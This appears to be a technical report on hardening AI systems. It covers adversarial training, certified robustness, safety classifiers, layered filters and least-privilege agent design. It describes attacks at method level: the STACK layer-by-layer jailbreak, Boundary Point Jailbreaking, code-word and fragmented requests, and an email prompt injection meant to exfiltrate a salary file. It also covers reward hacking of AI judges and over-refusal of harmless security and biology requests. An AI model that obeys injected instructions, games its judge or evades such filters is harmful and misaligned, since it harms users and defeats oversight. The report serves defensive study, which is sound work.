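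Developers could also use several independent helpers, so that at least one might detect an exploit that fools the others. Aouad and colleagues list combining reward models among the methods that earlier research found to reduce over-optimisation. But the invented usage policies fooled three judges, two of them stronger than the one used in training, so adding more similar language models may not provide much independence. A different kind of check, such as running a program to see whether it gives the right result, is less likely to make the same mistakes as a judge.

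Finally, developers can keep some checks out of the training signal. In studies where an AI judge gave the rewards, Lyu, Wang, Kenton and their colleagues all checked separately whether the final answers were right. They did not use the results in the reward, so they could tell when the judge had been fooled. If they had rewarded the models for passing a second AI check, training would have begun to favour answers that exploited that check's mistakes as well. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) found that realistic monitors used during training gave worse results than idealised ones.

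This separation is easiest for auditing tools, which can work without contributing to the reward. A reward model can't be isolated this way, because the main system learns from its scores. Developers can only limit how strongly they optimize the system against it, and keep other evidence out of training so that the system can't learn to exploit it.

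## Training the model to resist attack

The most direct way to protect a model, whether from human attackers or from another model trained against it, is to train it to make fewer exploitable mistakes. Researchers have tried this longest with image classifiers, where they can state exactly what an attacker may change. Developers of language models have borrowed some of these methods, but without an equally precise definition of the attack.

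### Attack, train, repeat

Adversarial training turns the worst-case formula from the first section into a procedure. The developer takes a batch of training examples, searches for a change to each one that makes the current model make a mistake, trains the model to answer the changed examples correctly, and moves on to the next batch. Each batch needs a new search because training has changed the model since the last attack.

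For images, the usual search is the one that Mądry and colleagues used in 2017. It works out which direction of change in each pixel value would raise the loss, moves every value a small step $a$ in that direction, and pulls back any value that has gone past the allowed limit $\epsilon$:

$$\delta \leftarrow \operatorname{clip}_{\epsilon}\big(\delta + a\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\big)$$

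Ten such steps require ten extra forward and backward passes through the network for every example, so training takes roughly eleven times as much computation as usual.

The search finds a damaging change, but not necessarily the worst one. If it finds a change with a loss of 0.4 and misses another with a loss of 3, training tries to reduce the first loss and may leave the second untouched. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that adversarial training therefore minimises only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Adversarial training doesn't guarantee robustness, so developers have to measure it by running the attacks they know.

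Changes outside the allowed set are a larger problem. A classifier trained against faint changes to every pixel has not learned to handle rotated images, stickers or a few heavily altered pixels. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* cites research suggesting that making a model more resistant to one kind of change can make it less resistant to another. The Go programs retrained against known attacks were also vulnerable to new ones.

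Models have slowly become better at resisting attacks limited to a fixed set of changes to the input. In 2017, the best model for sorting small photographs into ten classes was 46% accurate under attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed 186 robust models from a public leaderboard, and the best on the same task scored 75.28%, about one point above the 2024 record.

### Proving that no small change works

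A certificate replaces the search with a proof. The most widely used method is randomised smoothing. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the best possible guarantee for it in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The method adds random noise to every pixel value of an image and records the label that an ordinary classifier gives the result. It repeats this thousands of times with new noise and answers with the most common label. A small attack barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it can change only a limited share of the labels.

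Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise, $p_A$ the winning label's share of the votes and $p_B$ the runner-up's. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. No attack smaller than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can change the answer. The size of an attack here is the square root of the summed squares of its changes to all pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1.

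Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the classifier votes "cat" 90% of the time and "dog" the other 10%. Then $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is 1.28, $\Phi^{-1}(0.1)$ is −1.28, and the radius is 0.64. The proof works by finding the most fragile classifier that would produce these votes. That classifier has a straight boundary perpendicular to the attack, and an attack of size $r$ lowers its vote for "cat" to $\Phi(1.28 - r/\sigma)$. An attack of size 0.5 lowers the vote to 61%, and it reaches 50% only at 0.64. The theorem assumes nothing about how the classifier works, and Cohen and colleagues also proved that the votes alone can't guarantee a larger radius.

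The developer can only estimate the shares from a sample. Even if all 10,000 noisy copies get the same label, the developer can be 99.9% confident only that the true share is above about 99.93%. That caps the radius at about $3.2\sigma$, or 0.8 when $\sigma$ is 0.25. Guaranteeing a larger radius requires more noise, which also hides what the picture shows. On ImageNet, accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 67% to 44% when $\sigma$ rose from 0.25 to 1.

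*DensePure* (2022) reduced this loss by cleaning each noisy copy before classifying it. It used a diffusion model, an image generator that removes noise, and took a vote over 40 cleaned versions of each copy. The 2023 post's figures of 77.8% and 54.6% are for this defence and match the paper, but the post gave the attack sizes as 0.5/255 and 1.5/255 instead of 0.5 and 1.5. The guarantee covers changes 255 times larger than the post stated. The post also listed an accuracy of 84% on unaltered images beside both figures, but that applies only to the version certified at 0.5. The version certified at 1.5 scored 80.2%.

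The post's point that people can't see such changes still holds after the correction if the attacker spreads them across the image. In a photograph with 150,528 values, an attack of size 1.5 can move every value by just under one step out of 255. An attack of the same size could instead turn two values from one extreme to the other, which someone might notice.

Later research has mostly reduced the computation needed for certificates. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, trained a single model to clean and classify images in one pass. They compared it with a reduced version of DensePure that used a classifier of the same size and five votes instead of 40. DensePure certified 64.6% of images at radius 0.5 and 38.4% at radius 1, taking 52 minutes per image. The new model certified 62.6% and 45.2%, taking six seconds per image.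 A deeper version did better but remained below DensePure's published results, which relied on a stronger classifier.

Other methods need only one run of the model and give a certificate that doesn't depend on chance. They limit the model's Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which its output can change as its input changes. The constants of successive layers multiply, so ten layers that could each double a difference might together magnify it 1,024 times. Designers therefore limit each layer's constant to 1. If "cat" then leads the runner-up by a margin $M$, no attack smaller than $M/\sqrt{2}$ can change the answer. For example, a lead of 0.7 rules out attacks smaller than about 0.5.

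These constraints make networks hard to train well. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled such a network to 2 billion parameters. The network certified 22.4% of ImageNet photographs at radius 1, eight percentage points more than the earlier model in the comparison. It classified 41.0% of unaltered photographs correctly.

| Method | Certified at radius 0.5 | Certified at radius 1 | Guarantee |
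|---|---|---|---|
| Plain smoothing (2019) | 49% | 37% | Statistical |
| Smoothing with a diffusion model (2022) | 77.8% | 67.0% | Statistical |
| Cleaning and classifying in one pass (2025) | 64.0% | 51.2% | Statistical |
| Lipschitz-limited network (2026) | Not reported | 22.4% | Exact |

A certificate shows that an answer is stable, but the answer can still be wrong. Brau and colleagues note that a confidently wrong model stays confidently wrong throughout the certified region. These methods are also hard to apply to chatbots. Attention, the mechanism by which language models relate words to one another, multiplies parts of the input together, so there is no fixed limit on how much it can magnify a change. Brau and colleagues know of no attention-based model with Lipschitz certificates comparable to those of older image networks. Even if one existed, a guarantee about slight numerical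 changes would do little to rule out jailbreaks, which can reword a request completely.

### Five ways to train a language model

Developers of language models start with refusal training. They train the model on example conversations in which an assistant declines harmful requests, then reward it for refusing those requests and answering ordinary ones. This works well on plain requests but often fails against jailbreaks, as it did for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, partly because the training mainly changes the first few words of a reply.

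An instruction hierarchy is meant to help against prompt injection. The developer ranks the sources of text in a model's input, usually with the developer's own instructions at the top, the user's below them, and web pages, emails and other documents at the bottom. The developer then trains the model on examples where these sources conflict, rewarding it for obeying the higher-ranked one. This teaches the model to use rank when deciding what to follow, but instructions still reach it through the same input as all other text.

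StruQ, a defence from 2024, trains a similar distinction with a fixed input format that has separate sections for instructions and data. SecAlign adds preference training. For an input with a planted instruction, the developer supplies a good reply $y^+$, which does the user's task, and a bad reply $y^-$, which obeys the plant. With $\pi$ for the model in training, $\pi_0$ for the original model and $\beta$ for a constant that sets the strength of the training, a common method minimises

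$$-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta m}},\qquad m=\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^+)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^-)}$$

The loss falls as the good reply becomes more likely than before and the bad reply becomes less likely. If the good reply's probability doubles and the bad reply's halves, $m$ is $\log 4$. The model therefore learns which replies to avoid as well as which to imitate, but only from the planted instructions in its training set.

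Nasr and colleagues broke 12 defences, including StruQ and the later Meta SecAlign. Against StruQ, an attacking model wrote text at the start of the data section, and most of its attempts posed as messages from the system. An instruction hierarchy is probably vulnerable to the same trick, because it also depends on the model recognising where a message comes from. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) also cites a white-box attack that beat StruQ and SecAlign on up to 85–95% of new prompts.

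Circuit breakers are a defence against jailbreaks that acts on a model's internal signals instead of its choice of words. Training pushes those signals away from their original pattern on harmful text and keeps them unchanged on harmless text. A model that has begun a harmful answer should then be unable to continue it coherently, whichever jailbreak was used. This means the developer doesn't have to foresee the prompt. But training still depends on a collection of harmful examples, and circuit breakers failed completely against the adaptive attack by Nasr and colleagues.

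Developers can also train a model to reason about a written policy. During training, the model sees the policy, writes out how the policy applies to a request, and earns reward for conclusions that fit it. Later it reasons about the policy from memory. In principle, it can then apply a rule to a disguised request unlike any of its training examples. It can't settle cases that the policy leaves unclear, and longer reasoning failed to help OpenAI's early models with those cases.

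Nasr and colleagues see the failures of StruQ, Meta SecAlign and circuit breakers as a repeat of what happened with image models. Training against a fixed set of attacks teaches a model to resist those particular attacks. The image defences that lasted generated new attacks throughout training, adapting them as the model improved. Even these defences protected only against the kind of attack used in training.

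OpenAI took the same approach with GPT-5.6, training it against an automated attacker. The model is much better at resisting prompt injection, which is encouraging, though other changes may explain part of the improvement.

### What hardening costs

Researchers often report a robust model's accuracy without an ordinary model's score, so readers can't see how much accuracy was lost in making the model robust. Bunzel compared the two kinds of model on four standard image tests. On unaltered images, robust models scored on average between 3.5 and 17.5 percentage points lower than ordinary models of the same or a closely related design. When the comparison included only models of exactly the same design, the range was 4 to 14 points. Only two comparisons favoured the robust model, both by less than half a point.

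The most robust model on the ten-class task correctly classifies 93.6% of unaltered photographs, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model. This small difference in accuracy means that the robust model makes about 13 times as many errors when nobody is attacking. The comparison overstates how much robustness reduces accuracy, because the two models also differ in design, but these are the options a company actually has. On ImageNet, the ten most robust models averaged 77.9% accuracy on unaltered photographs, 13 points below the best ordinary model.

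When a defence makes a chatbot less useful, much of the loss comes from refusals of harmless requests. Bayoumi and colleagues measured these refusals for a defence that adds safety instructions to every request and has the model reread its reply before releasing it. This isn't a training method, but a trained defence could be judged in the same way. On 250 harmless questions worded to look harmful, the defence raised the share refused from 9.6% to 19.6% for a small Qwen model and from 8.0% to 25.6% for a small Llama model. It also reduced the share of harmful requests on which an attacker with ten attempts succeeded against the Qwen model, from 74.3% to 45.0%.

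The increase in false refusals also varied widely between models. Adding a reminder about safety raised them by about one point for Qwen and almost 15 for Llama, so a developer can't assume that a result from another model will hold for their own. Ordinary users would see fewer false refusals than these figures suggest, since most of their questions don't sound dangerous, but people who work in security or medicine might see nearly as many.

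These defences also require extra computing. Adversarial training requires it once, while the model is being built, but randomised smoothing requires it for every image. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual requirement at 10,000 to 100,000 runs of the model per image. It replaces most of those runs with a calculation based on one run, which was up to 494 times faster on small devices such as a Raspberry Pi. The calculation approximates the model's response to noise, which the repeated runs would have measured directly.

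### When anyone can retrain the model

All these defences depend on the attacker having to use the model as its developer left it, which is no longer the case once the developer publishes the parameters. A safety classifier is a separate program, so someone who downloads the model can choose not to run it. Refusals are part of the model, but the user can train it further (fine-tune it) on examples of compliance until it stops refusing. Developers of open-weight models therefore need safeguards that survive further training by an attacker.

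One approach is adversarial training with the attacker's fine-tuning inside the loop. Let $A_k(\theta)$ be the parameters after a simulated attacker has trained the model for $k$ steps on harmful material. The developer looks for starting parameters $\theta$ that are useful now but would still do badly at the harmful task after the attack:

$$\min_{\theta}\; L_{\text{useful}}(\theta) - \lambda\, L_{\text{harmful}}\big(A_k(\theta)\big)$$

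Here $\lambda$ sets how much ordinary performance the developer will give up for resistance. Every simulated step takes computing time, so $k$ has to be fairly small, but a real attacker can take more steps. The attacker can also use different training settings or data from those the developer simulated.

*TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit that tests 21 open-weight models with nine kinds of tampering, notes that designers often report that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps. Independent testers have found that the best defences resist only several hundred. The results differ partly because researchers choose different attacks and measures of success, which makes it easy to test a defence against an attack it happens to resist well.

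*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) also reports that attackers don't need elaborate methods, and *A Few Steps Further* (2026) addresses why protection weakens as training continues. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) proposes making the simulated attacks larger. This follows the logic of adversarial training, but the developer still has to guess how much effort an attacker will make.

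### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Fine-tuning can quickly undo a refusal because the model has already learned the answer. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested whether a model that had never learned the answer would be harder to misuse. The researchers built a multi-stage filter to remove biology text that could help someone make a weapon. They then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch to compare filtered training data with unfiltered data.

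The filtered models had much less knowledge of the dangerous topics, and the researchers observed no loss of unrelated abilities. To simulate an attack, the researchers then fine-tuned the models on biological threat material for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, roughly as much text as 3,000 novels. The models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected by existing methods applied after training.

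The result makes sense because removing a refusal takes little training, while teaching a model a subject takes a lot of relevant text and computing. The attacker also has to collect that text, and someone who knows enough to recognise it may need the model's help less. Still, the researchers tested their own defence, and the record of other tamper-resistant methods is a reason to wait for outside tests.

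The same study showed that a filtered model could still reason about and use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, for example after a web search. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can restrict what the search tool returns, but someone running a downloaded model can connect it to any source.

The experiment also tested for dangerous knowledge with proxy questions rather than attempts to make a weapon, and its models were far smaller than today's best. A more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from general biology, which no developer would want to remove. Developers have to decide what to filter before training begins, because changing the filter later means retraining from scratch.

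Data filtering works best where a small body of specialised knowledge creates most of the danger and few users have a legitimate need for that knowledge. Cybersecurity is a much harder case because finding a flaw in a program takes largely the same knowledge as fixing it, and a model trained without that knowledge would be a poor programmer.

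## Filters around the model

Developers who can't leave dangerous knowledge out of a model can still use a safety classifier to check what people ask and what the model answers, and to flag or block harmful exchanges. The classifier may be a separate model that reads the text or a detector that reads the main model's internal signals.

### The path of one request

Suppose a user wants help making a nerve agent and disguises the request as a riddle about cooking. In a system with every common layer, the request meets five checks:

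1. An input classifier reads the prompt. It catches plain requests and familiar disguises, but may mistake a new riddle for a harmless one.
2. The main model may see through the riddle and refuse, as its developer trained it to.
3. If the model starts to answer, a detector reads its internal signals. The model has to work out what the riddle means, so these signals may reveal the subject even if the text never names it.
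4. An output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it, and can cut it off partway.
5. Later, the company searches its records for patterns, such as an account that has set off hundreds of alarms.

The last check comes too late to stop the first harmful answer, and it works only if the company keeps records. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* lists required data retention among the safety measures that came with Fable 5 in June 2026, so users give up some privacy for this check.

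### Filters trained from written rules

The best-documented filters are Anthropic's, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained them on examples generated from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content in ordinary language. For example, it permits explaining the properties of household chemicals but forbids explaining how to purify restricted ones. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers for each category. Software then translates them, rewords them and puts them into the form of known jailbreaks. The researchers also add harmless questions to limit false alarms. To cover a new danger, they change the constitution and generate new examples.

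The output classifier estimates after every token whether the complete answer will be harmful, and stops the answer once the estimate passes a threshold. Users can therefore read replies as the model writes them.

Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a prototype protected by filters. The jailbreak had to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, each with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. About 183 people actively participated and spent an estimated 4,720 hours, a figure that could be off by a third or more. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions.

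But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a commercial product. A later version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%.

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to try to make a guarded model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did over the next two, one of them with a clearly universal jailbreak. An automatic grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough, which is help a real attacker would lack. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week so that people could keep working on the same target.

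### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes two ways attackers got past the older design. They could scatter a request through a long, harmless-looking prompt and have the model put it together, or they could have the model answer in code, for example by calling chemicals food flavourings. The output classifier had no access to the prompt, so it couldn't interpret the code words.

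Anthropic's remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. The drawback is that the attacker's text now reaches the classifier that checks the answer. In Bayoumi and colleagues' defence for small open models, the output check reads only the answer, so the attacker's prompt never reaches it. Anthropic's tests favour including the prompt, since testers found serious weaknesses about half as often per query when the classifier could read it.

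The exchange classifier took 50% more computation to run than the older pair of filters. To reduce this, the researchers put a simple detector called a linear probe in front of it. A probe applies learned weights to signals that the main model has already computed and adds up the results. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this takes about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate classifier takes about 8 billion. In the final system, the probe scores every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a classifier. The system then combines the two scores.

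| System | Serious weaknesses found | Test queries | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost, older filters = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older input and output filters | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

A serious weakness here means an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found no universal jailbreak.

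This is encouraging, but the counts are small. At the older system's rate, testers would have found an average of about 3.7 serious weaknesses in 198,000 queries, and would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Cunningham and colleagues also report that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

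The reduction in computation is much clearer than the improvement in refusals, which depends on the comparison. Anthropic compares the new system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but when the researchers rebuilt the older design for this study, its rate was only 0.073%. Compared with the rebuilt version, refusals fell by about a third.

### Small error rates and large numbers

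Even a tiny rate of false alarms affects many people. Suppose a company receives 10 million requests, 100 of them harmful, and its classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. The classifier blocks 95 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, so more than 99% of its alarms are false. At a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, it would block 5,000 harmless requests, and at the prototype's 44%, it would block 4.4 million.

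A single alarm is therefore weak evidence against a user. Repeated alarms are stronger evidence, but they can also come from harmless work, because one user's false alarms are not independent. If they were, someone who sent 1,000 harmless requests would probably set off at least one, but the chance of setting off ten or more would be about one in nine million. A virologist may set off ten in a morning of ordinary work, so a reviewer has to look at what the person was asking.

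The company can trade false alarms against missed attacks by moving the classifier's threshold. Suppose harmless requests get scores on a bell curve centred on 0 and harmful ones on a curve centred on 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 3 blocks 0.13% of harmless requests and misses 16% of harmful ones. Lowering it to 2 reduces the misses to 2.3%, but also blocks 2.3% of harmless requests, about seventeen times as many as before.

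### Fable 5's safety margin

Anthropic deliberately set Claude Fable 5's classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls these requests a "safety margin", which Anthropic made much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A weak jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifiers' boundary reaches only material in the margin, which is unlikely to do harm, but a universal jailbreak would get past the whole margin.

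The cost falls mainly on people who work in security. In a fuller account of the rules, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups:

| Group | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing code to exploit a flaw | Block, until Anthropic can better verify who is asking |
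| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as part of the margin |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, with some false alarms |

A professional hired to test a bank's defences therefore can't use Fable 5 for much of the job. When the classifiers block a request, Anthropic tells the user and passes the request to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, so the user often gets a weaker answer instead of none. In June, after researchers reported a bypass, Anthropic added another classifier, which also flags a larger number of harmless coding and debugging requests.

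Soon after Fable's launch, Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* said the model's filters were almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model. Anthropic has since narrowed its biology classifier, which now blocks many fewer harmless requests but still blocks some as a safety margin.

### When layers multiply protection

Several imperfect layers can be much stronger than one, but only if they fail on different attacks. For three layers, the chance that an attack gets past all of them is

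$$P(\text{1 misses})\times P(\text{2 misses}\mid\text{1 missed})\times P(\text{3 misses}\mid\text{1 and 2 missed})$$

If each of three layers misses 10% of attacks and their errors are independent, only 0.1% of attacks get through. If all three miss the same attacks, 10% get through, as many as with one layer.

A fairly small weakness shared by all the layers removes most of the benefit of combining them. Suppose each of three layers misses 10% of attacks, including the 5% of attacks that use a disguise none of them can detect. If their other misses are independent, about 5% of attacks get past all three, which is 50 times the rate for fully independent layers. Attackers who discover the disguise will start using it, so a test on old attacks can make the layers look more independent than they are.

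Sharma and colleagues measured what each layer added, using a sample of prompts from their first bounty programme. The attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no safety training and 14% against one trained to refuse, so refusal training made little difference to these attacks. An input classifier reduced the success rate to 2%, and an output classifier reduced it to 0.5%.

Layers are more likely to fail on different attacks if they use different evidence. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a text classifier agreed less about which jailbreak attempts looked harmful than two text classifiers did, even though all of them were trained on much the same examples. Combining the probe with one classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers, and used less compute.

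The arrangement of the layers matters too. If either of two layers can block a request, an attacker must get past both. If the second layer checks only what the first one flags, and a request is blocked only when both flag it, getting past either one is enough. With two independent layers that each miss 10% of attacks, the first arrangement lets through 1% of attacks and the second lets through 19%.

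Bayoumi and colleagues ran into this problem with an early design that protected the model only when a classifier judged a prompt risky. The classifier judged 116 of 300 harmful requests safe, and those accounted for 73% of the successful attacks. The researchers dropped this gate and applied the defence to every request. Anthropic's system also has a gate, but it is very cautious, and its probe sends on more than 100 times as many exchanges as the system finally refuses.

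Adding layers that can each block a request also adds false alarms. Three layers that each wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless requests could together block up to 0.3% of them, or 30,000 in 10 million.

### Defeating the layers one at a time

Even independent layers offer much less protection if an attacker can work on them separately. Suppose an attempt has a 1% chance of getting past each of three layers. An attacker who must beat all three at once needs a million attempts on average. An attacker who can see which layer blocked the request can find something that beats the first layer, keep it, and move on to the next. That takes about 100 attempts per layer, or 300 in all, because the attempts needed for each layer add up instead of multiplying.

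In *STACK*, a study by FAR.AI and the UK's AI Security Institute, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) tested attacks on a system they built from open models. It had an input filter, a main model with 14 billion parameters and an output filter. They set the filters to refuse 15% of harmless requests, which is too strict for practical use and favours the defender. An attack that rewords requests persuasively never succeeded on a set of unambiguously dangerous requests, even with 40 tries at each. The STACK attack, which finds a way past each component in turn and then combines these methods, succeeded on 71% of them.

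McKenzie and colleagues also developed an attack on a stand-in system and then used it on the real target, where it succeeded on 33% of requests. This figure somewhat overstates what an outsider could achieve, because the researchers picked the best candidates by trying them on the target's separate filters. The output filter also checked only complete answers. The researchers say the transferred attack would not have worked against a filter that checks the answer as the model writes it, as Anthropic's does.

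With the filters switched off, STACK did worse than persuasion alone, because the text aimed at the filters interfered with the request. Attackers can't always combine solutions without making them less effective, so the total of 300 in the example is a best case for them.

Companies can make this kind of attack harder by hiding which layer blocked a request. At the time of the study, Claude Opus 4 revealed this directly, and attackers could infer it for GPT-5. McKenzie and colleagues recommend making all refusals look alike and running every request through all the layers, so that a quick refusal doesn't reveal that the input filter blocked it. They also advise companies not to release their filters or closely related ones, because attackers could practice on them.

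Users have good reasons to want to know when a filter has intervened, but attackers can also learn from Anthropic's notice to Fable 5 users that a classifier was responsible. The company had tried secrecy elsewhere, quietly giving worse answers to people who asked for help training frontier language models. Understanding AI reports that a strong backlash soon led Anthropic to pass those requests openly to Opus 4.8 instead.

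### A search that needs only yes or no

Hiding the layers probably wouldn't stop an attack that only needs to know whether a request got through. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, most of them at the AI Security Institute, built such an attack (*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, 2026). It works up from easier versions of a forbidden request and uses borderline cases to detect small improvements. They ran it in November 2025 against the classifiers on two companies' models, and used a simple jailbreak found by people to get past the models' own refusals.

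| Target | Queries | Cost of queries | Average score on new biology questions | Best score in 50 queries per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's classifiers on Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 660,000 | $330 | 68% | 80.4% |
| OpenAI's input classifier on GPT-5 | 800,000 | $210 | 75.6% | 94.3% |

The scores measure how much of the expected harmful detail the answers contained, and the averages leave out empty replies. Both averages were zero without the attack. The figures for Anthropic reflect some extra prompting to draw out fuller answers. Without that prompting, the average was 25.5%.

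The automated attack used more than three times as many queries as all the human red-teamers of Anthropic's newer system combined, so a test that takes many hours of human work can still involve few queries compared with an automated attack. The attack came a few days before the newer system's trial on live traffic, so it doesn't show directly how that system would have fared. Anthropic's researchers later used the same method successfully against the classifiers on newer Claude models.

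The $330 figure leaves out most of what an attacker would have to spend. Davies and colleagues needed months to develop the method, and they withheld important details from the paper. Experienced engineers who tried to rebuild the method from the paper found that they would need to do substantial further research. At least in the OpenAI test, Davies and colleagues also used accounts that the company had agreed not to ban.

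That exemption matters because the search sets off so many alarms. If half of the 660,000 queries set off an alarm, and the company closed each account after 100 alarms, the attacker would need about 3,300 accounts. A $10 deposit on each would raise the cost of the attack from $330 to more than $33,000.

Davies and colleagues think that checks on single exchanges can slow this attack but probably can't prevent it. They recommend monitoring large batches of requests for the patterns that a search produces. The fifth check is therefore essential against automated attacks, even though it can't stop any one answer. It also has to recognise accounts that belong to the same attacker. Otherwise, the attacker can divide the requests among many accounts, so that the few alarms on each look like ordinary errors.

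### The Minimal Standard

*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, says there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them. FAR.AI has proposed a starting point, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which Timm and colleagues published alongside the leaderboard that put prices on jailbreaks.

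Under Version 1.0, developers should use reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, so that no known or easily found combination of common jailbreak techniques reliably gets practical help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks. FAR.AI says a model that fails to meet this standard is certainly behind the state of the art.

FAR.AI recommends five measures for reaching the standard:

- Monitor the model's reasoning, which may reveal a harmful plan before the model encodes its answer.
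- Monitor its internal signals.
- Use separate input and output filters that can read common encodings and take the whole conversation into account.
- Train the model to put the developer's instructions above the user's.
- Test combinations of jailbreaks, because they often work better than single ones.

Reasoning monitors and filters that process the whole conversation make it harder to hide a request in fragments or an answer in code words. Internal signals provide evidence that text filters lack, which makes shared errors less likely.

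The five measures do much less against the two newer attacks. The STACK study advised hiding which layer blocked a request, and Davies and colleagues advised looking for a search spread over many requests, but none of the measures does either. Like the leaderboard, the standard leaves out adaptive attacks, including Boundary Point Jailbreaking and the search method behind STACK. Timm and colleagues plan to cover them in later versions. For now, a developer could meet the standard and still be vulnerable to both attacks.

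*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says that every weakness FAR.AI found already has a known defence. This is fair for the fixed attacks in its tests, and it makes the weaker models' failures hard to excuse. Catching up may still take time, though. Timm and colleagues say developers can meet the standard just by adopting published methods, but they also attribute the strongest safeguards to more than a year of repeated testing and improvement.

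## Limiting what a compromised model can do

Training and filters both try to stop attacks from fooling a model. Designers can also assume that some attacks will succeed and limit the harm they cause. Gleave favoured this approach, called fault tolerance, in 2023. Its basic rule is least privilege, which means giving each part of a system only the permissions it needs for its current job.

Suppose a user tells an assistant, "Send Priya a summary of this morning's email." One of the emails is from a stranger and contains hidden text telling the assistant to send the user's salary file to the stranger's address. The assistant reads that text in the same input as the user's request and may mistake it for an instruction from the user. If it does, and it can open files and send email, no other safeguard keeps the stranger from getting the file.

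Summarizing an inbox doesn't require access to the user's files. If ordinary software withdraws that access before the assistant opens the inbox, the stranger can't get the salary file, even if the hidden text fools the model. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) also advises designers never to give an agent more access than its user has, and to replace powerful tools with narrow ones. For example, the `find` command can run programs on the files it finds, so an agent should get a tool that only searches.

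Besides choosing the right tools for an assistant, a designer sometimes has to control how it combines them and what data it uses them on. For example, an assistant that tidies tax documents into a folder needs to search for files and move them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an injected instruction could make the assistant use those same abilities to find sensitive files and put them on a public network drive.

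### One model plans and another reads

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues built a system for this called CaMeL, which they described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It would handle the request about Priya as follows:

1. A planning model sees the user's request and a description of the available tools, but none of the email. It writes a short program that fetches the morning's messages, has them summarised, looks up Priya's address and sends her the summary.
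2. Ordinary software runs the program. It fetches the messages and stores them without showing them to the planning model.
3. A second model, the reading model, summarises the messages. The hidden text may fool it, but it has no tools, so it can only return text.
4. The software labels the summary with where it came from and who may read it. Before sending anything, it checks the labels against rules that the designer has written.
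5. Priya gets the summary. No line of the program opens the salary file, so the stranger gets nothing.

Security researchers call this protection control-flow integrity. If the planning model wrote a program with several branches, untrusted text may affect which one runs, but it can't add a step.

The labels matter when the task does involve a file. Suppose the user says, "Send the person who wrote this email the file they ask for." The program has to open a file and send it to an outsider, and hidden text in the email could make the reading model return the name of the salary file. The attacker would then get that file without changing any step of the plan. A rule that files may go only to people already allowed to read them would stop this, because the outsider isn't on the salary file's list. The software would block the email or ask the user.

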